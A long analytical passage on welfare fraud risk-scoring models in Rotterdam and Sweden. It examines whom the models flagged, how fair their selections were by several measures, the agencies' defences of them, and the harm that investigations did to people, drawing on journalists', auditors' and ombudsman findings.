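The journalists later let her enter her details into their reconstruction of the model. It started from an imaginary person with average values on all 315 variables and a score of 0.3483. When she entered that she had no plan for finding work, the score rose to 0.4174. Twenty years in the same home lowered it to 0.3891, and living outside central Rotterdam raised it back above 0.4. Changing the sex from male to female raised it to 0.5123. After she added her adult son, who doesn't live with her, and her divorce, the score was 0.643, which counted as high risk.

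The city may have given her a different score, since she didn't enter everything it had on file. The size of each step also depends on what came before it. But the result gives a fair idea of the kind of facts that could have put her on the list.

Ceelie really was a divorced woman with a grown-up son and no plan for finding work, so an interview could not have corrected any of those facts. The investigators asked about a bank transfer that had no visible connection to them, and could close the case only by finding that her benefit was in order. Nothing they learned would have lowered her score. In the version of the model that the city tried out in 2017, the extra investigation could have raised it.

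Ceelie kept her benefit, so by the city's standard the review worked. She told the journalists that the investigations had driven her to suicidal thoughts and that she was considering legal action against the city over the algorithm. "They don't know me, I'm not a number," she said. In its own privacy review, the city called a re-examination quite a burden for the person concerned and argued that this favoured the model, since better selection would spare more people who had done nothing wrong. That argument is good if the model selects people much better than chance. In Ceelie's case, however, it selected someone the city had already cleared once, though one case can't show how often that happened.

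### Random samples and themed checks

Ceelie's first investigation, in 2015, took place before the model existed, so only the second is evidence against it. Until 2021, the city used the model alongside its existing methods of choosing people to interview, which were random samples and themed checks of a particular group. It investigated up to 6,000 people a year. The model selected around 1,000 of them, and never more than a third in any year. Everyone had the same interview, however they were chosen.

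Officials manually filtered a spreadsheet to pick people for themed checks. The project team tried to reproduce the criteria for these checks but could not, so in that respect the officials' method was even harder to examine than the model. The table shows Gemeente Rotterdam's published results for several groups.

| Group investigated | People | Benefit stopped | Money claimed back | Either or both |
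|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier random sample | 771 | 12.6% | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| Men living alone | 3,957 | 18.8% | 10.9% | 27.2% |
| Men living in someone else's home | 2,401 | 23.5% | 8.0% | 25.8% |
| Women living in someone else's home | 1,013 | 20.4% | 6.1% | 25.0% |
| 2017 trial, random group | 101 | 8.9% | 24.8% | 30.7% |
| 2017 trial, high scorers | 151 | 22.5% | 23.8% | 40.4% |

The three large themed checks found something in 25 to 27 percent of cases, hardly more than the earlier random sample. They ended benefits more often but led to fewer repayments. Some small checks of very specific groups found something in 56 to 75 percent of cases.

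Repayments were unusually common in both groups of the 2017 trial, including the one the city picked at random, so the model's 40 percent should not be compared directly with the 27 percent for men living alone. The project team thought the high rate might be due to the large number of people who shared housing costs, or to a change in the choices investigators made. If investigators' choices were the cause, they affected the results about as much as the model did. It is fairer to compare each method with the random sample closest to it. By that measure, the model did about 32 percent better than chance, and the check of men living alone about 12 percent better. The city also reported that from 2018 to 2021 the model led to more stopped benefits and repayments than either of the other routes.

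The themed checks, which officials designed themselves, were also far more lopsided by sex. Women were just over half of all recipients but only 18.5 percent of the people in the checks based on housing situation, compared with 44 percent of the model's high scorers. The objection that the model flagged men and women at different rates therefore applies more strongly to the themed checks.

A themed check could harm a person just as much. In February 2018, a man whom WIRED calls Oran learned by letter that he was under investigation. He had health problems and was getting a monthly loan from a relative. The city asked him to document the loan and agree to pay it back. He did both, but investigators still pursued him for fraud. The city decided to withhold €6,000 from his future payments to cover the loan and fines. After two appeals, he cleared his name in June 2021 and got the money back.

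Oran suspected that an algorithm had picked him and asked for his data. The files showed that he had been part of a selection of single men. The model had also placed him in the top 15 percent, partly because of his postcode, a history of depression and social workers' assessments, but the city did not investigate him for that reason. His case is hard to reconcile with the city's statement in 2023 that nobody had wrongly been labelled a fraudster. The appeal finally corrected the mistake, more than three years after the first letter.

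Random selection gives everyone the same chance of an invitation, so nobody has to decide which group deserves attention. It satisfies demographic parity, apart from chance variation. However, more people with nothing wrong in their claims have to bring their bank statements to an interview.

### Why the city stopped using the model

Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021, before Lighthouse Reports and WIRED published their exposé in March 2023. Both newsrooms reported this.

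Auditors pressed the city to be more open about how it built the model and to show how it prevented bias. The city's internal audit department delivered its advice in February 2021, at the request of a director in the Work and Income department. The city's independent court of audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, published its report, *gekleurde technologie*, that April.

The court of audit found that nobody had overall responsibility for the city's algorithms and that their developers did not coordinate enough with the people who used them. It could not trace how the city had made its ethical choices for the welfare model. It also criticised the city for not evaluating whether algorithms did better than older methods. That criticism seems too broad for the welfare model, which the city had tested against a random group in 2017. The findings on responsibility and openness are harder to dispute. The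 city accepted all six of the court's recommendations.

Within days, the trade union FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) asked the council to stop profiling people until it was clear whether and how this could be lawful. They wanted the city to help recipients with their paperwork instead. According to a written answer in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, Rotterdam said it looked critically at whether variables could discriminate. The city conceded that it needed to keep better records of those checks.

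Accounts of the pause differ slightly. *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*, an article on the local government news site Gemeente.nu, says the city switched the model off immediately after the court's report. The city's privacy review suggests a more gradual end. The city built its last version in 2020 and finished the resulting investigations during 2021. In June 2021 it marked several variables as possible stand-ins for nationality and planned to leave them out of a model for 2022, so it seems to have meant to repair the model and keep using it. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it suspended the model because its own tests had found bias that it could not remove, despite changing the selection of variables four times. The two explanations are compatible, since the auditors' criticism may well have made the city less willing to try a fifth time.

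The city had already stopped using the model when the journalists presented their results in 2023. It largely accepted the results, saying that its own tests had led to similar conclusions and that a model of this kind could never be completely free of bias or the appearance of it.

### The replacement

While the old model was on hold, Rotterdam selected people at random and worked on a new model, which it hoped to use in 2023. The plan in Gemeente Rotterdam's privacy review addressed many of the earlier faults. The data scientists would train the new model only on people the city had investigated at random in the previous five years, so that tips and themed checks could not distort it. They would leave out every variable from a free-text field, because caseworkers' descriptions of people were too subjective. The model would also be a "glass box", simple enough for staff to explain an individual's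 score.

To prevent indirect discrimination, the team planned to measure how closely each variable correlated with characteristics such as sex, age, nationality and ethnic origin. The size of a correlation, ignoring its sign, runs from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). The team would remove any variable at 0.3 or above and look more closely at those between 0.25 and 0.3.

A check of this kind can miss variables that are harmless alone but revealing together. If k variables are unrelated to each other and each has a correlation r with a characteristic, their combined correlation R with it follows from

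R² = k × r²

Ten variables with a correlation of 0.24 would all pass. If they did not overlap, together they would give R² = 10 × 0.0576 = 0.576, a combined correlation of about 0.76. Real variables do overlap, which usually lowers the combined figure, but it could still be high. The city planned a second check that could catch this. Before using a list, it would compare the people selected with all recipients. For example, if 40 percent of recipients were women, 40 percent of those selected should be women too.

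The city was less careful in its plan about whether the model would be useful. The model had to do at least 1 percent better than random selection. At a base rate of 21 percent, that would mean about two more breaches per thousand investigations if the city meant 1 percent, or ten if it meant one percentage point. The city also wrote that the model would be more effective than random selection "by definition" because it learned from random cases. That doesn't follow. Random cases make the training data more representative, but a model can still learn nothing useful from them, especially after the team has removed many of its best predictors.

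The replacement model was never used for a real selection, unlike one that Amsterdam later piloted. In June 2023 the city told the council that it had stopped the work. The newspaper AD reported that the city had called off the new system, while the letter from Gemeente Rotterdam that September used the word "paused". The Algorithm Register later stated that the city stopped because it had failed to rule out bias. The decision came three months after the exposé, so if the journalists influenced the city, it was more likely over the replacement than over the old model. But council minutes had already recorded doubts about whether a transparent and lawful version was possible.

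In November 2023, Algorithm Audit's commission of outside experts concluded that a city could use profiling to select people for re-examination under strict conditions. The court of audit returned to the subject in 2024 with a milder report, *Kleur bekennen*. According to Gemeente.nu, the court found more than 60 potentially risky algorithms when the city's register listed 20, and it called internal supervision weak. The court also objected that officials were making ethical choices that belonged to elected politicians. Gemeente Rotterdam (2025) has since drawn up a general framework for its use of algorithms.

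The re-examinations continue. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Afdoeningsvoorstel motie 'Check de gemeentelijke check'* (2024), a reply to a council motion, promised to include a leaflet in plain Dutch with every invitation, explaining what the interview is for, how to prepare, and that the recipient may bring someone along. The city also planned to ask people afterwards how they had experienced the interview. The motion had called on the city to tell recipients explicitly that re-examinations are not fraud investigations, which suggests that many had not seen them that way.

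As of December 2026, Rotterdam has shown no public sign of resuming work on a welfare model. It would probably gain less from one than before. In 2023, consultants found nothing wrong in 89 percent of re-examinations. If the city chose most of those people at random, as it was doing at the start of that year, the base rate had fallen to about 11 percent, perhaps because of the looser rules on gifts and shared homes. A new model with the old one's 50 percent advantage over random selection would then find a problem in about 16 or 17 of every 100 investigations.

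## Whom Sweden's model selected and how its fairness was tested

In Sweden, Försäkringskassan pays temporary parental allowance to parents who stay home from work with a sick child. More than 900,000 people applied in 2017, and an average claim covers about two days. Officials can check most claims by asking the employer whether the parent was off work and the preschool whether the child was absent. These checks are more factual than Rotterdam's re-examinations, so their results are better evidence of whether someone made a mistake.

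### From random checks to a risk profile

Concern about the benefit predates the model. In the spring of 2006, researchers ran a randomized experiment in which they told some parents that officials would check their next claims with employers and preschools. These parents then claimed less. *Excess use of Temporary Parental Benefit* (2007), a working paper from the research institute IFAU, used the results to estimate that excess use made up 22.5 percent of the benefit's cost. The share was 28 percent of men's use and 19 percent of women's, a difference that is relevant to whom the model selected.

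In 2008 the government started requiring a certificate of absence from the child's preschool or school. It dropped the requirement at the end of 2012, after heavy criticism of the paperwork, and expected Försäkringskassan to compensate with better checks. The agency tested a risk profile, a machine-learning model that scores applicants, in 2013 and 2014 and then began using it routinely.

Selection by the model soon replaced most of the random checks. According to Försäkringskassan's *Felaktiga utbetalningar av tillfällig föräldrapenning* (2018), a report on wrongful payments of the benefit, staff checked about 93,000 claims in 2013, all chosen at random. In 2017 they checked fewer than 20,000, of which only 1,065 were chosen at random. The number of people who had a claim checked fell from about 85,000 to 8,600, or from one applicant in ten to one in a hundred.

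Staff found mistakes for 64 percent of the 7,401 people the model picked in 2017, compared with 34 percent of the random claims. In the trial of Rotterdam's model, the corresponding figures were 40 and 31 percent. The Swedish comparison slightly overstates the model's advantage, because staff sometimes checked several claims from the same flagged person, which gave them more chances to find a mistake. The agency had also begun to record every error, however small. When it examined 1,013 of the random claims more closely, it found that 23 percent would have led to a wrong payment of a day or more.

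### Three years of refusals

Lighthouse Reports sent freedom-of-information requests in nine countries and found Försäkringskassan the least open agency by a wide margin, although Sweden has one of the world's oldest freedom-of-information laws. From October 2021 on, the agency refused to release the model's code or inputs, or to say whether it had trained its models on random samples or how many people a model had flagged. When the journalists asked for information they knew was in the agency's annual reports, the agency told them it was confidential. A senior official, apparently forgetting that one of the reporters was copied in on an email, wrote "let's hope we are done with him!"

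The agency's usual reason was that fraudsters could use the information to avoid detection. It also told Computer Weekly, in a statement reported in *Swedish authorities urged to discontinue AI welfare system*, that the Administrative Court of Appeal in Stockholm had upheld this position.

The argument is reasonable for the model's inputs. If four claims in a month raised the score, a parent who knew this could stop at three. The argument is much weaker for results by sex or country of birth, because nobody can change these traits to avoid a check. The agency declined to explain how publishing those results would help anyone cheat. It had also already published some of the figures it later refused to give. Its 2018 report listed how many people the risk profile had picked each year since 2014 and how many of them had errors.

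Försäkringskassan also defended its methods by pointing to the scale of the fraud. It estimated that it wrongly paid out 1.3 billion kronor of this benefit a year and that parents took 800 million of that on purpose. Lighthouse found that the estimate came from a random sample in which caseworkers had never examined intent. The agency had counted every claim with two or more wrong days as fraud, which covered nearly a quarter of the faulty claims. With a threshold of four days, the share would have been just over 6 percent. The agency refused to justify its two-day threshold.

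The Inspectorate for Social Security (ISF), which supervises Försäkringskassan, eventually gave the journalists the dataset that the agency had refused to release. Its five versions break down the 5,082 people whom the model picked in 2017, and the 1,047 in the random sample, by sex, country of birth, foreign background, income and education. For each group, the data give the number of people with and without a mistake in their application. Under the official Swedish definition, people have a foreign background if they or both their parents were born abroad.

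### Groups the model flagged more often

Lighthouse used the random sample to estimate the makeup of all 977,730 applicants. For example, men made up 43.94 percent of the sample, so it assumed the same was true of all applicants. (Försäkringskassan's own report counts 904,248 applicants in 2017. The difference hardly affects comparisons between groups, because it changes every group's estimated size in the same proportion.) The table shows how many times higher each figure was for the group named first.

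| Groups compared | Chance of a flag | Chance of a flag for people with nothing wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, against men | More than 1.5 | More than 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign background, against Swedish background | Close to 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No university degree, against a degree | 3.31 | More than 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below the median, against above | 2.97 | More than 3 | 1.09 |

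Lighthouse tested whether chance could explain the gaps by drawing 10,000 new samples from the data and counting how often a gap reversed direction. It concluded that the gaps were statistically significant.

Lighthouse also found that the model was more likely to miss mistakes by men, people with a Swedish background, graduates and people with higher incomes. But the agency checked so few people that the model missed most mistakes in any case. If a third of all applicants had made a mistake, that was more than 300,000 people, and the model found about 3,000 of them. It missed about 99 percent of the women with mistakes and about 99 percent of the men. Computer Weekly's statement that the system was largely ineffective at identifying men and rich people who had committed fraud is therefore true but misleading.

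### Women and men in 2017

Ratios do not show how many people were involved, so the following table estimates those numbers from the published figures. It splits the 5,082 flags between women and men by assuming that a woman was exactly 1.5 times as likely to be flagged as a man. It uses the agency's 64 percent as the model's overall precision, although that figure covers 7,401 people, and Lighthouse's ratio of 1.08 to calculate a separate precision for each sex. The estimates also assume that 34 percent of both women and men had made a mistake, since Lighthouse found in the random sample that women did not make more mistakes than men.

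| Estimate for 2017 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 548,100 | 429,600 |
| Flagged | 3,340 | 1,740 |
| Flagged, something wrong | 2,080 | 1,170 |
| Flagged, nothing wrong | 1,260 | 570 |
| Share of the group flagged | 0.61% | 0.41% |
| Precision | 62% | 67% |
| False positive rate | 0.35% | 0.20% |

One false positive rate is 1.73 times the other, which agrees with Lighthouse's own result of "more than 1.7". The calculation did not use that result, so the table is probably close to the real counts.

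About 1 in 290 mothers with nothing wrong in their applications were investigated that year, compared with about 1 in 500 such fathers. In total, over 1,800 people with nothing wrong in their applications were investigated, and more than two thirds of them were women.

These numbers also contain the best argument for the model. To find as many people with mistakes through random checks, the agency would have had to check about 9,700 people instead of 5,082. About 3,600 women and 2,800 men with nothing wrong would have been among them, far more than in the table. On this reckoning the model spared faultless women as well as faultless men, only it spared the men more. (The saving is somewhat smaller if the model's 64 percent partly reflects the extra claims that staff checked.)

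Still, the gap between women and men is hard to justify. Women made no more mistakes than men in the random sample, and the IFAU experiment had found less excess use among them a decade earlier. The model's flags were also slightly less reliable for women, so the agency can't say that it looked at more women because the model was better at judging them. The agency might even have found more mistakes by replacing the lowest-scoring women on its list with the next-highest-scoring men, though average precision doesn't show whether those men's claims contained more mistakes.

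### Where the measures disagree

The results for people with a foreign background are harder to judge. The model flagged them about 2.5 times as often as people with a Swedish background, and its flags for them were more often correct. An official judging by precision could conclude that the model, if anything, flagged too few of them. But among people with faultless applications, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to be investigated as those with a Swedish background.

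The link between precision and the false positive rate explains how both can be true:

false positive rate = flagging rate × (1 − precision) / (1 − error rate)

where the error rate is the share of the whole group with a mistake. High precision lowers the false positive rate, but a high flagging rate can more than cancel this out. To bring precision for people with a foreign background down to the level for everyone else, the agency would normally have to flag more of them, including people with lower scores. That would put even more people with nothing wrong under investigation. If error rates differ between groups, no imperfect model can have equal precision and also make both kinds of wrong prediction (false flags and missed mistakes) equally often in each group.

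Error rates did apparently differ between groups here. Lighthouse's text doesn't give the rate for each group, but the formula allows a rough estimate. If people with a foreign background made up between a fifth and a third of applicants, and the overall figures matched the table above, then 45 to 50 percent of them had a mistake in their application, against about 30 percent of people with a Swedish background. The estimate is shaky because the random sample probably included only two or three hundred people with a foreign background. The same kind of calculation suggests higher error rates among people without a degree and people with lower incomes.

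This explains only part of the over-selection. If the model had flagged people in proportion to their mistakes, it would have picked people with a foreign background about 1.6 times as often, not 2.5. Lighthouse measured this directly using equal burden, which compares a group's share of all flags with its share of all people with mistakes. All four groups had a larger share of the flags than of the people with mistakes.

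A higher error rate isn't evidence of more cheating either. Caseworkers interviewed for Försäkringskassan's 2018 report said parents quite often did not know the rules or filled in the application wrongly. If this caused many of the errors, a clearer form might have prevented them with less trouble for everyone than an investigation.

### ISF's verdict and the agency's reply

ISF had similarly concluded in 2018 that the model, as then designed, did not meet the standard of equal treatment. It compared each group's share of the mistakes in the random sample with its share of the mistakes that the model found. In the rebuilt numbers, women account for about 56 percent of mistakes among all applicants but 64 percent of those the model found.

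Försäkringskassan rejected this. In a public reply, it argued that it was unclear whether ISF's tests were "accepted ways of testing equal treatment".

It had a point, because there was no single accepted test, and there still isn't. Two years earlier, the American newsroom ProPublica had found that COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending, wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals more often than white ones. The company behind COMPAS rejected the measure, and researchers have since listed dozens of definitions of fairness, some of which are incompatible. ISF's test is also incomplete. It covers only people with mistakes, so a model could pass it while wrongly flagging many more women than men.

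The choice of fairness test matters less when several tests give similar results. Lighthouse applied six definitions of fairness to ISF's data and found significant differences between groups on all of them. When women are compared with men, the main measures also agree on which group was worse off. By 2024 Försäkringskassan no longer disputed the analysis, and argued instead that selection is not a disadvantage because a person makes the final decision.

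### The agency's own equal-treatment procedure

After ISF's report, Försäkringskassan designed a test of its own. Lighthouse obtained a document that describes the procedure, which has three steps:

1. The agency compares a group's share of the random sample with its share of the people whom the model picked. The group fails if its share has doubled or halved, or if it has moved by more than 30 percentage points. If it passes, the agency stops there and makes no adjustment for that group.
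2. If the group fails, the agency compares its share of the people picked with its share of those who turned out to have a mistake. A difference of more than 10 percentage points is another failure.
3. If the group fails again, the "values unit" of the legal department decides whether the agency can use the model anyway.

Women made up 56 percent of the random sample and, in the rebuilt numbers, about 66 percent of the people the model picked. That difference of ten percentage points is well within the limit, so the agency would have stopped at the first step. When Lighthouse ran all the groups through the procedure, only people with higher education failed this step. They were underrepresented, with a share of the people picked that was half their share of the random sample. Every group passed the second step, so the agency could have kept using the model unchanged.

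The limits are so wide that a much more lopsided model would also have passed. The share of men could have fallen from 44 percent to just over 22 percent without counting as halved. The model would then pick about 3.5 women for every man (Lighthouse puts it at nearly four), and a woman would be 2.8 times as likely as a man to be investigated.

The result also depends on the size of the group, which has nothing to do with fairness. Suppose a model flags members of a minority 2.5 times as often as everyone else. If they are 10 percent of applicants, they will be 22 percent of the people flagged, which is more than double their share of applicants, so the model fails. If they are 25 percent of applicants, they will be 45 percent of the people flagged, which is less than double, so the model passes even though it treats each of them just as unequally.

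The second step would rarely catch anything the first had missed, even if the agency applied it to every group. Most of the people the model picked had a mistake, so each group's share of them can't differ much from its share of everyone picked. With the numbers in the table, women would pass even if the model were wrong about 45 percent of the women it flagged and 18 percent of the men. Neither step measures how often people without a mistake come under investigation.

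Lighthouse also objected that the agency tests each characteristic separately, so it would not notice if immigrant women fared much worse than either immigrants or women in general. Lighthouse called the procedure self-serving. With a test this limited, the agency would seldom have to change anything, though the document doesn't prove a motive.

The procedure's effect in practice is uncertain. The agency confirmed in an interview that it uses the procedure, but would not say how often or with what results. When the journalists asked why it needed such a procedure if an investigation was not a disadvantage, the agency said only that it had found this "appropriate".

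### Later versions and missing tests

All these results come from a single year. In 2018 Försäkringskassan planned to look into changing the risk profile to make it more accurate, so the model it withdrew in 2025 may have treated people quite differently from the one in the data. Lighthouse asked for the same figures for later years, but the agency refused.

Nobody outside the agency knows why the model flagged these groups more often, either. It may have used sex or country of birth directly, or it may have used something correlated with them. For instance, if the score rose with the number of days a parent had claimed, and mothers claimed more days than fathers, the model would have flagged more women without any information about sex. The journalists could not test such explanations without access to the model. They also could not examine two characteristics together, because the five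 versions of the dataset have no common key that would link a person's sex to their background.

Försäkringskassan reported that the risk profile picked 7,401 people in 2017, but the data from ISF include 5,082, and the difference is unexplained. The ratios would stay about the same if the missing people were a random selection, but could be too high or too low if most of them came from one group.

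Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection of Försäkringskassan in 2025. In its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), IMY cited Lighthouse's article and asked how the selection worked, which personal data it used and whether the agency had assessed the privacy risks. IMY later closed the case without ruling on any of these questions.

Swedish agencies seldom look for unequal treatment unless someone complains. Riksrevisionen's *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), a national audit office report on seven agencies, found that Försäkringskassan had compared rejection rates for people born in Sweden and abroad a few times, but that only the police had used such a comparison to look for ethnic discrimination. This suggests that Försäkringskassan does not regularly use the equal-treatment procedure, unless it regards its selection models as a separate matter.

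Försäkringskassan has done more to examine its staff. Colleagues listen to each other's phone calls with applicants, sit in on meetings about cases and discuss what might lead to unequal treatment. The agency told Riksrevisionen that caseworkers tended to assume that people with foreign-sounding names did not speak Swedish, and wrote to them instead of phoning, which could make their cases take longer. The agency can find habits this way that statistics on flags would not show, but it can't learn whom a model selects.

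Several agencies told the auditors that they were unsure how to study ethnic discrimination without breaking data protection rules. Most had not looked into which methods they could use. The Swedish government agreed that discrimination could go unnoticed as a result, and instructed the Equality Ombudsman to help agencies examine the risk in their own work.

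## How Swedish investigators handled flagged parents

Ordinary caseworkers checked the claims of some parents whom the Swedish model flagged, on the assumption that the parents might simply have made a mistake. According to Lighthouse Reports and Amnesty International's press release *Sweden* (2024), the parents with the highest scores went automatically to control investigators, who handle suspected fraud. Försäkringskassan kept the details secret, so outsiders don't know how high a score had to be to send someone to a control investigator, or how many of the 5,082 people in the 2017 data were sent to one.

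### A score in place of a caseworker's suspicion

A control investigation starts from the suspicion that someone has knowingly given false information, or knowingly failed to report a change, to get money. Normally a person has to form that suspicion. Under Försäkringskassan's *Kontrollutredning* (2026), the handbook for control investigators, a caseworker who notices something untrue in a claim must judge from the file whether the claimant may have done it on purpose. Tips from the public can also start an investigation, but an anonymous tip normally has little or no value as evidence and can never show on its own that a claim was wrong.

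For the highest scorers, the score replaced the caseworker's judgement, a role it was poorly suited to. If the agency trained the model on outcomes like those in the 2017 data, which do not separate accidents from fraud, a high score meant that the parent was likely to have made a mistake and was at best weak evidence of intent.

The handbook's three-sentence section on "risk-based controls", the agency's term for cases it finds by analysing patterns in its data, does not cover how much weight an investigator should give to such a flag. The agency is more careful with unconfirmed information that some investigators may hear while taking part in intelligence work against organised crime. A colleague has to start and handle any resulting case, because it is hard to keep rumours apart from what the file contains.

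Control investigators who received a high scorer apparently had no such safeguard. Even if nobody showed them the score, the case reached them as one of suspected intent. Rotterdam's income consultants, by contrast, probably didn't know how the city had chosen the person in front of them. (The handbook dates from June 2026, after Försäkringskassan had stopped using the parental allowance model, so some details may have been different while the model was running.)

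### What control investigators can do

Ordinary caseworkers can settle most claims by asking the parent's employer and the child's preschool. Control investigators can go further, and Försäkringskassan expects them to use methods that are unusual in normal casework. They look at the person's other benefits and sometimes at payments to a spouse or live-in partner. How far back they look depends on the case. Doubts about two days at home with a sick child could therefore lead to a review of the family's housing allowance.

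Investigators can question anyone they have reason to believe can help, including neighbours. Private individuals don't have to answer, and the investigator should tell them so. Investigators can read public social media pages, logging in with a special work profile if needed. They may not invent a false identity or keep a person under surveillance.

Investigators can also visit people at home, always in pairs. The handbook describes a visit as a major intrusion into private life and tells investigators to consider milder methods first. The claimant decides whether to let them in. It is unclear how often investigators visited parents flagged by the model. Such visits were probably uncommon, since they seldom reveal whether a child was ill on a particular day months earlier.

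Amnesty International wrote that the investigators have "enormous power" and listed social media, schools, banks and neighbours as their sources. The list is accurate but omits the limits on investigators. They must have a reason for each question and, if several methods would work equally well, choose the least intrusive. Applicants must provide the information the agency needs. Once the agency has granted a benefit, however, it must prove that the payment was wrong, and the recipient may decline to answer.

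An investigator can also close a case because they believe the person's explanation. In one of the handbook's examples, somebody reports that a woman receiving full sickness compensation for a mild brain injury has a job. She tells the investigator that she has recently moved to a new town and makes up jobs when new friends ask, because she doesn't want to tell them about the injury. The investigator compares her explanation with her medical certificate, finds it credible and closes the case. A score could not have produced this result, because it depended on an official asking her and being willing to change their mind.

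### Is an investigation a disadvantage?

Anders Viseth defended the agency's fraud algorithm by arguing that an investigation is no disadvantage because a human always makes the final decision. That argument holds only if the investigation itself does not harm the parent.

Försäkringskassan's handbook warns investigators that an investigation can have serious consequences for a person, be distressing to know about, and intrude on someone's privacy. It says they should therefore start one only when there are grounds for it, and finish it quickly.

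Delay is the most concrete harm. Temporary parental allowance replaces pay that a parent has already lost, so a late payment leaves a gap in the household budget. The agency accepts in its handbook that an application under control investigation will probably take longer than normal. After six months without a decision, the applicant can demand one in writing. The agency then has four weeks to decide the case or reject the demand, and must reject the demand if the investigation is still going on. The parent can appeal against the rejection, so a claim for two days' pay could in principle end up in court before the agency has decided it. Some parents did run short of money, but Lighthouse Reports gave no figures for how many or how long they waited, so the extent of the harm is uncertain.

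Other parents may not have noticed the investigation, because an investigator could close a case without contacting the family if the employer and the preschool confirmed the dates at once. According to the handbook, it is often unsuitable to tell people about an investigation that led to no action, so some parents would never know there had been one. This spares them some worry but also prevents them from objecting. David Nolan of Amnesty International asked how people could challenge a decision when they were unlikely to know that an algorithm had flagged them.

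Viseth's position is also hard to reconcile with the agency's equal-treatment procedure, because if an investigation were harmless, it would hardly matter who was investigated. The agency called the procedure "appropriate". It could have given a better explanation by saying that a public authority should treat people equally even when little is at stake, or that it wanted to preserve public trust.

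Human decisions can also be biased. The model flagged people with a foreign background more often, and the national audit office reported in 2026 that caseworkers tended to write to them instead of phoning, which could slow down their cases. Some people may have been disadvantaged by both.

### Police reports and convictions

Tracking the highest-scoring parents from flag to outcome would best show whether investigators cleared those the model had wrongly flagged. The agency did not release such figures, but Lighthouse Reports obtained totals for all control investigations of temporary parental allowance.

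| Step | Cases |
|---|---|
| Control investigations in 2022 | 5,520 |
| Cases the agency reported to the police | 1,686 |
| Cases in which prosecutors reported an outcome in 2023 | 1,054 |
| Convictions | 166 |
| Plea bargains | 83 |
| Neither | 805 |

Not all of the 5,520 cases came from the model. Caseworkers, other authorities and members of the public can also set off an investigation, and the share of each is unknown. The 1,054 outcomes in 2023 may also include cases that the agency had reported before 2022, so the table doesn't follow one group of people from start to finish. ("Plea bargains" is the journalists' term. It presumably refers to penalty orders, which allow a suspect to accept a punishment without a trial.)

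About 24 percent of the outcomes were convictions or plea bargains. Lighthouse concluded that very few of the agency's fraud allegations reach the courts and that courts rarely find intent. Some people who cheated were probably never convicted because nobody could prove they meant to. A criminal court needs much stronger proof than a benefit agency, and the sums are often small.

At the time, the agency had to report every suspected benefit crime to the police. Its staff reported 30.5 percent of the cases. In the other 3,834, they apparently did not find enough to suspect a crime, even though the investigations were opened because of suspected intent. Some of the people in those cases may still have had to pay money back for an honest mistake.

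These numbers support part of Viseth's argument, because the investigators did not treat every case they received as fraud. They also count against sending people to a fraud investigator because of a score. If most cases ended without a police report, many could have started with an ordinary caseworker asking the parent to check the dates.

### How two wrong days became fraud

Försäkringskassan estimated that parents deliberately took 800 million kronor of this benefit a year. The estimate relied on the agency's rule that two or more wrong days in an application meant fraud. Caseworkers had found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2 percent of applications in the random sample used for the estimate.

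In a sample of 1,000 applications, about 202 would contain a wrong day. Under the two-day rule, a little under 50 of those would count as fraud. If the agency had required four wrong days, it would have counted only about 13 as fraud and treated the rest of that group as mistakes, based on the same evidence.

Suppose a father stays home with his son on Wednesday and Thursday but enters Monday and Tuesday on the form by mistake. The rule classifies him as a fraudster because he claimed two days on which he worked, even though he would have received the same amount with the right dates. If a mother deliberately claims a single day on which she worked, the rule treats it as an honest mistake. Without investigating intent, the agency couldn't tell which kind of misclassification was more common.

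A stricter threshold would remove about three quarters of the supposed fraudsters but less than three quarters of the 800 million, because applications with four or more wrong days cost more on average than those with two or three. The agency had no evidence of intent behind any of the 800 million.

The agency thus relied on human judgement to defend its individual cases but did not use it in the estimate. According to Lighthouse, the estimate shaped the public debate and helped the agency obtain funding and new legal powers.

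### The ombudsman's criticism

In the autumn of 2024, the Parliamentary Ombudsman (JO) twice severely criticised the agency's control investigations. Neither case involved parental allowance or the model, but both are relevant because Viseth's argument depends on the quality of such investigations.

The first decision, JO's *Försäkringskassan får allvarlig kritik för att i samband med en kontrollutredning* (2024), concerned a man on sickness benefit. The agency had heard that he was repairing and selling things. Investigators obtained a list of his payments through Swish, a Swedish mobile payment service, and phoned him about it. He did not deny the sales, but explained why he had made them and why they didn't necessarily mean he could work. Immediately after the call, the investigators began phoning people who had sent him money. They reached twelve within a few days, and most confirmed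 that they had bought something.

The ombudsman, Thomas Norling, found the calls unnecessary because nobody disputed the sales and the payment list was enough to estimate their number. Some of the payments came from periods when the man was not receiving sickness benefit. Norling thought the timing gave the impression that the investigators had decided to make the calls before hearing the man's account. This is a serious problem for the idea that a human decides, because someone who has already settled on the next step is not really reviewing the case. The ombudsman had criticised the agency for similar failings several times in the preceding years.

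The second decision, JO's *Försäkringskassan får allvarlig kritik för att med anledning av bl.a. en kontrollutredning* (2024), was about a home visit. An anonymous tipster had claimed that a woman did not need the personal assistance the agency was paying for. Two officials came to her home without warning at 9:30 one morning, and one of her assistants let them in. When the woman, who was sitting in bed, asked whether they had the right to come in unannounced, they said they did.

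The officials were wrong to enter the woman's home without her consent. The law allows officials to meet a claimant but not to enter a home without consent, and Norling held that they should normally give notice so that the person can think about it beforehand. Even then, consent may not be entirely free, because someone who refuses a visit can lose the benefit if the circumstances justify it. The agency argued that the woman had never expressly asked the officials to leave, but Norling replied that people have no duty to do so when an authority has entered their home unlawfully.

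Försäkringskassan's *Historik* (2026), a log of changes to the handbook, lists several revisions from June 2025 that took account of such decisions. Investigators must now tell people that they can refuse entry, and must record that they asked for consent and received it. The agency also deleted a passage that described the purpose of a visit as looking for signs that a couple lived together.

Another example in the handbook still fits poorly with the ombudsman's view. An anonymous tipster sends an extract from Facebook and claims that a woman on sickness compensation has started a riding school. Two investigators visit her farm unannounced, see that it could not house a riding school, and accept her explanation that she had described a dream. The Facebook post makes this tip stronger than the one in the ombudsman's case, but the example gives no reason why the investigators could not have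 phoned her first.

### ISF's review of cases from 2024

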